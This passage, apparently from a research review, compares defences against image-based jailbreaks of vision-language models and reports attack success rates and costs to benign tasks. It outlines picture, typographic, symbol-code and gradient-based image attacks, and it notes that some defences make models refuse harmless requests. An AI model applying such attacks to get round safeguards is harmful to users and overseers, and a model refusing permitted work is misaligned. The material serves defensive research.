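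The threshold in JRS-Rem is meant to leave harmless requests alone, since their normalised shifts are usually below 0.1. On LLaVA-1.5, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to zero reduced the ASR on HADES only from 12.4% to 11.4%, but lowered accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 64.0% to 59.3%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 preserved the model's accuracy but left the ASR at 51.8%.

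### Results by type of image

Zou and colleagues compared ShiftDC with ECSO and AdaShield on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first three rows below are averages, calculated for this report, of their results on the eight MM-SafetyBench scenarios outside politics and professional advice. The last row gives their results on FigStep.

| Image | No defence | AdaShield | ECSO | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 17.7% | 11.7% | 8.9% | 7.9% |
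| Keyword | 52.7% | 12.7% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Combined | 53.3% | 13.1% | 18.8% | 10.3% |
| FigStep | 62.4% | 12.4% | 9.7% | 8.5% |

All three defences stopped most of the successful typographic attacks, but AdaShield stopped only about a third of the successful picture attacks and the other two about half. There was less room for improvement on the picture attacks, and some of the remaining successes may not be real, because Zou and colleagues counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, even a confused description of a picture.

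Over all 13 scenarios, the defences appear much less effective. ShiftDC lowered the rate for pictures from 45.4% to only 38.0%, because the political and professional questions keep the average high.

The type of image made little difference when the text still contained the request, which a defence could work from in either case. Wei and colleagues tested five defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B with explicit HADES requests, and the attack success rates for pictures and keywords were within three points of each other under every defence. With AdaShield, for instance, the rates were 28.4% for pictures and 26.5% for keywords.

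### How the five defences compare

The next table gives Wei and colleagues' results on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The HADES columns show the ASR for combined images in each text condition, and the last two columns show scores on ordinary tasks, where higher is better.

| Defence | HADES, explicit | HADES, implicit | ScienceQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 67.0% | 64.0 | 32.1 |
| AdaShield | 29.0% | 35.2% | 39.5 | 27.3 |
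| ECSO | 31.6% | 44.1% | 57.8 | 30.1 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 60.4% | 64.1 | 30.0 |
| CMRM | 74.5% | 52.6% | 45.2 | 15.3 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 35.3% | 64.0 | 31.6 |

JRS-Rem had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) for explicit requests and barely reduced performance on the ordinary tasks. Its advantage over AdaShield disappeared when only the image supplied the harmful term. This is consistent with a method built from explicit requests, but on InternVL-Chat JRS-Rem still had a far lower ASR than AdaShield for these implicit requests, at 3.6% against 20.5%.

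Wei and colleagues were testing their own method, and they used the static version of AdaShield and an incomplete version of ECSO. They also estimated JRS-Rem's direction from HADES but ShiftDC's from MM-SafetyBench and ordinary training data. The choice of dataset doesn't explain JRS-Rem's result, because estimating its direction from MM-SafetyBench gave almost the same rate on HADES, 13.2%. The choice may have hurt ShiftDC, which lowered the ASR by 36 points on MM-SafetyBench's explicit combined images but only 12 on HADES.

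The ranking of the other defences depends on who tested them. ShiftDC did better than AdaShield and ECSO in Zou and colleagues' experiments, but much worse than both on HADES here. The results for CMRM differ even more. In its developers' tests, CMRM reduced LLaVA-1.5's unsafe rate to about 3% on the VLSafe requests and lowered the ScienceQA score by less than two points. In Wei and colleagues' test, it reduced the ASR for explicit requests with combined images by 33 points on MM-SafetyBench but only 10 on HADES, and it lowered the ScienceQA score by 19 points.

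Different images could explain part of this. VLSafe pairs requests with harmless photographs, so the shift from a blank image may estimate the effect of those photographs well but the effect of HADES's harmful pictures poorly. The difference in images wouldn't explain the damage to ordinary tasks. Liu, Shang and colleagues' paper also gives two formulas for the correction with opposite signs, which makes the method easy to implement incorrectly. It is unknown whether this affected the later test, but CMRM's poor scores there are only weak evidence about the method itself.

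JRS-Rem's 12.4% is also lower than the 26.1% that Li and colleagues measured for LLaVA-1.5 on the HADES requests without an image. The judges differ, but JRS-Rem may be making the model more likely to refuse harmful requests in general, as well as undoing the image's effect.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who knew the defence could get around it. With full access to the defended model, they made gradient-based changes to part of the image in 100 HADES examples. The best version of this attack succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 12% for an attack developed without knowledge of the defence. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who searches for different pictures or rewrites the text.

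JRS-Rem had less to improve on newer models. It lowered the ASR for explicit HADES requests from 14.9% to 2.8% on Qwen2-VL and from 2.4% to 0.9% on Qwen3-VL-8B. The Qwen tests didn't include the implicit condition, in which Azulay and colleagues found the larger Qwen3-VL models much more vulnerable.

All three activation methods need to read and change the model's internal states. Developers can use them on their own models, and so can anyone who runs an open model, but a company that reaches a model only through an online interface can't. Safety prompts and captions don't require access to internal states.

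### The cost to harmless requests

A defence that makes a model refuse everything would reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to zero, but it would also block harmless requests. AdaShield's prompt seems to cause a milder form of this problem on LLaVA-1.5, whose ScienceQA score fell by 24.5 points. The same prompt lowered InternVL-Chat's score by only 2.8 points, so a developer would need to measure the drop on each model.

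Zou and colleagues found that AdaShield's prompt moved the activations of both harmful and harmless inputs towards the "unsafe" side. This may help the model refuse harmful inputs, but it may also make the model more likely to refuse harmless ones.

How much AdaShield lowers performance is uncertain even for one model. In Wei and colleagues' test, it lowered LLaVA-1.5's total score on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images, by 463 points from an undefended score of 1,755. In Zou and colleagues' test, the score fell by only 9 points from 1,863. Both groups used the static prompt, so something else in their set-ups must have differed.

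Wei and colleagues probably overstate how much ECSO reduces performance on ordinary tasks. They left out its first step, in which the model checks its own answer, so captions replaced harmless images too. They also report the same MM-Vet score, 30.1, for all three of their main models with ECSO, although the undefended scores range from 32.1 to 39.5. Such an exact match is unlikely, so the figure may be an error.

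Zou and colleagues tested for false alarms directly by asking four models to classify harmless inputs as safe or unsafe, with and without ShiftDC. ShiftDC raised the share wrongly called unsafe by at most 1.6 percentage points. However, the inputs came from general benchmarks, whose questions about subjects such as science diagrams and street scenes rarely resemble harmful requests.

A harder test would pair a picture of a weapon with a question about its place in a museum, or a picture of a medicine with a question about storing it safely. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that some models already refuse more harmless questions when an image is attached. ScienceQA and MME scores wouldn't show this problem, and a defence that moves such inputs further towards refusal could make it worse.

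### Checking the answer

An output classifier checks the model's response and blocks it if it is harmful. Instructions for making [restricted item] are much the same whether the user typed the request, showed a photograph of the item or printed its name in an image, so the classifier doesn't have to recognise the picture or read the words in it.

MLLM-Protector, an early defence of this type, uses trained models to detect and correct harmful answers. Liu and colleagues report that it lowered the ASR of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA from 72.1% to 26.1% on the full MM-SafetyBench.

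In 2026, Azulay and colleagues tested a small classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, on responses to their symbol-code attack. It flagged most of the responses that complied with the harmful request and rarely flagged refusals. The attack had succeeded on up to 97.5% of requests, so a small text classifier could catch many attacks that the models had failed to refuse. Azulay and colleagues recommend that developers use output classifiers as one of several defences.

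The test covered only the symbol code, although the same reasoning should apply to pictures and typographic attacks. Refusals are also easy for a classifier to recognise as safe, so a better measure of the classifier's drawbacks would be how often it blocks useful answers to harmless questions, such as advice on storing a dangerous chemical safely.

Some answers are harmful only in combination with the image. If a user shows [restricted item] and asks whether "this equipment" is ready to use, the answer may be a harmless-looking "yes". Even a classifier that receives the image may miss such cases, as Llama Guard mostly did in Hu and colleagues' check on VLSBench. An output classifier can ignore how the request arrived if the answer itself contains the dangerous information, but otherwise it needs the image and the ability to understand it.
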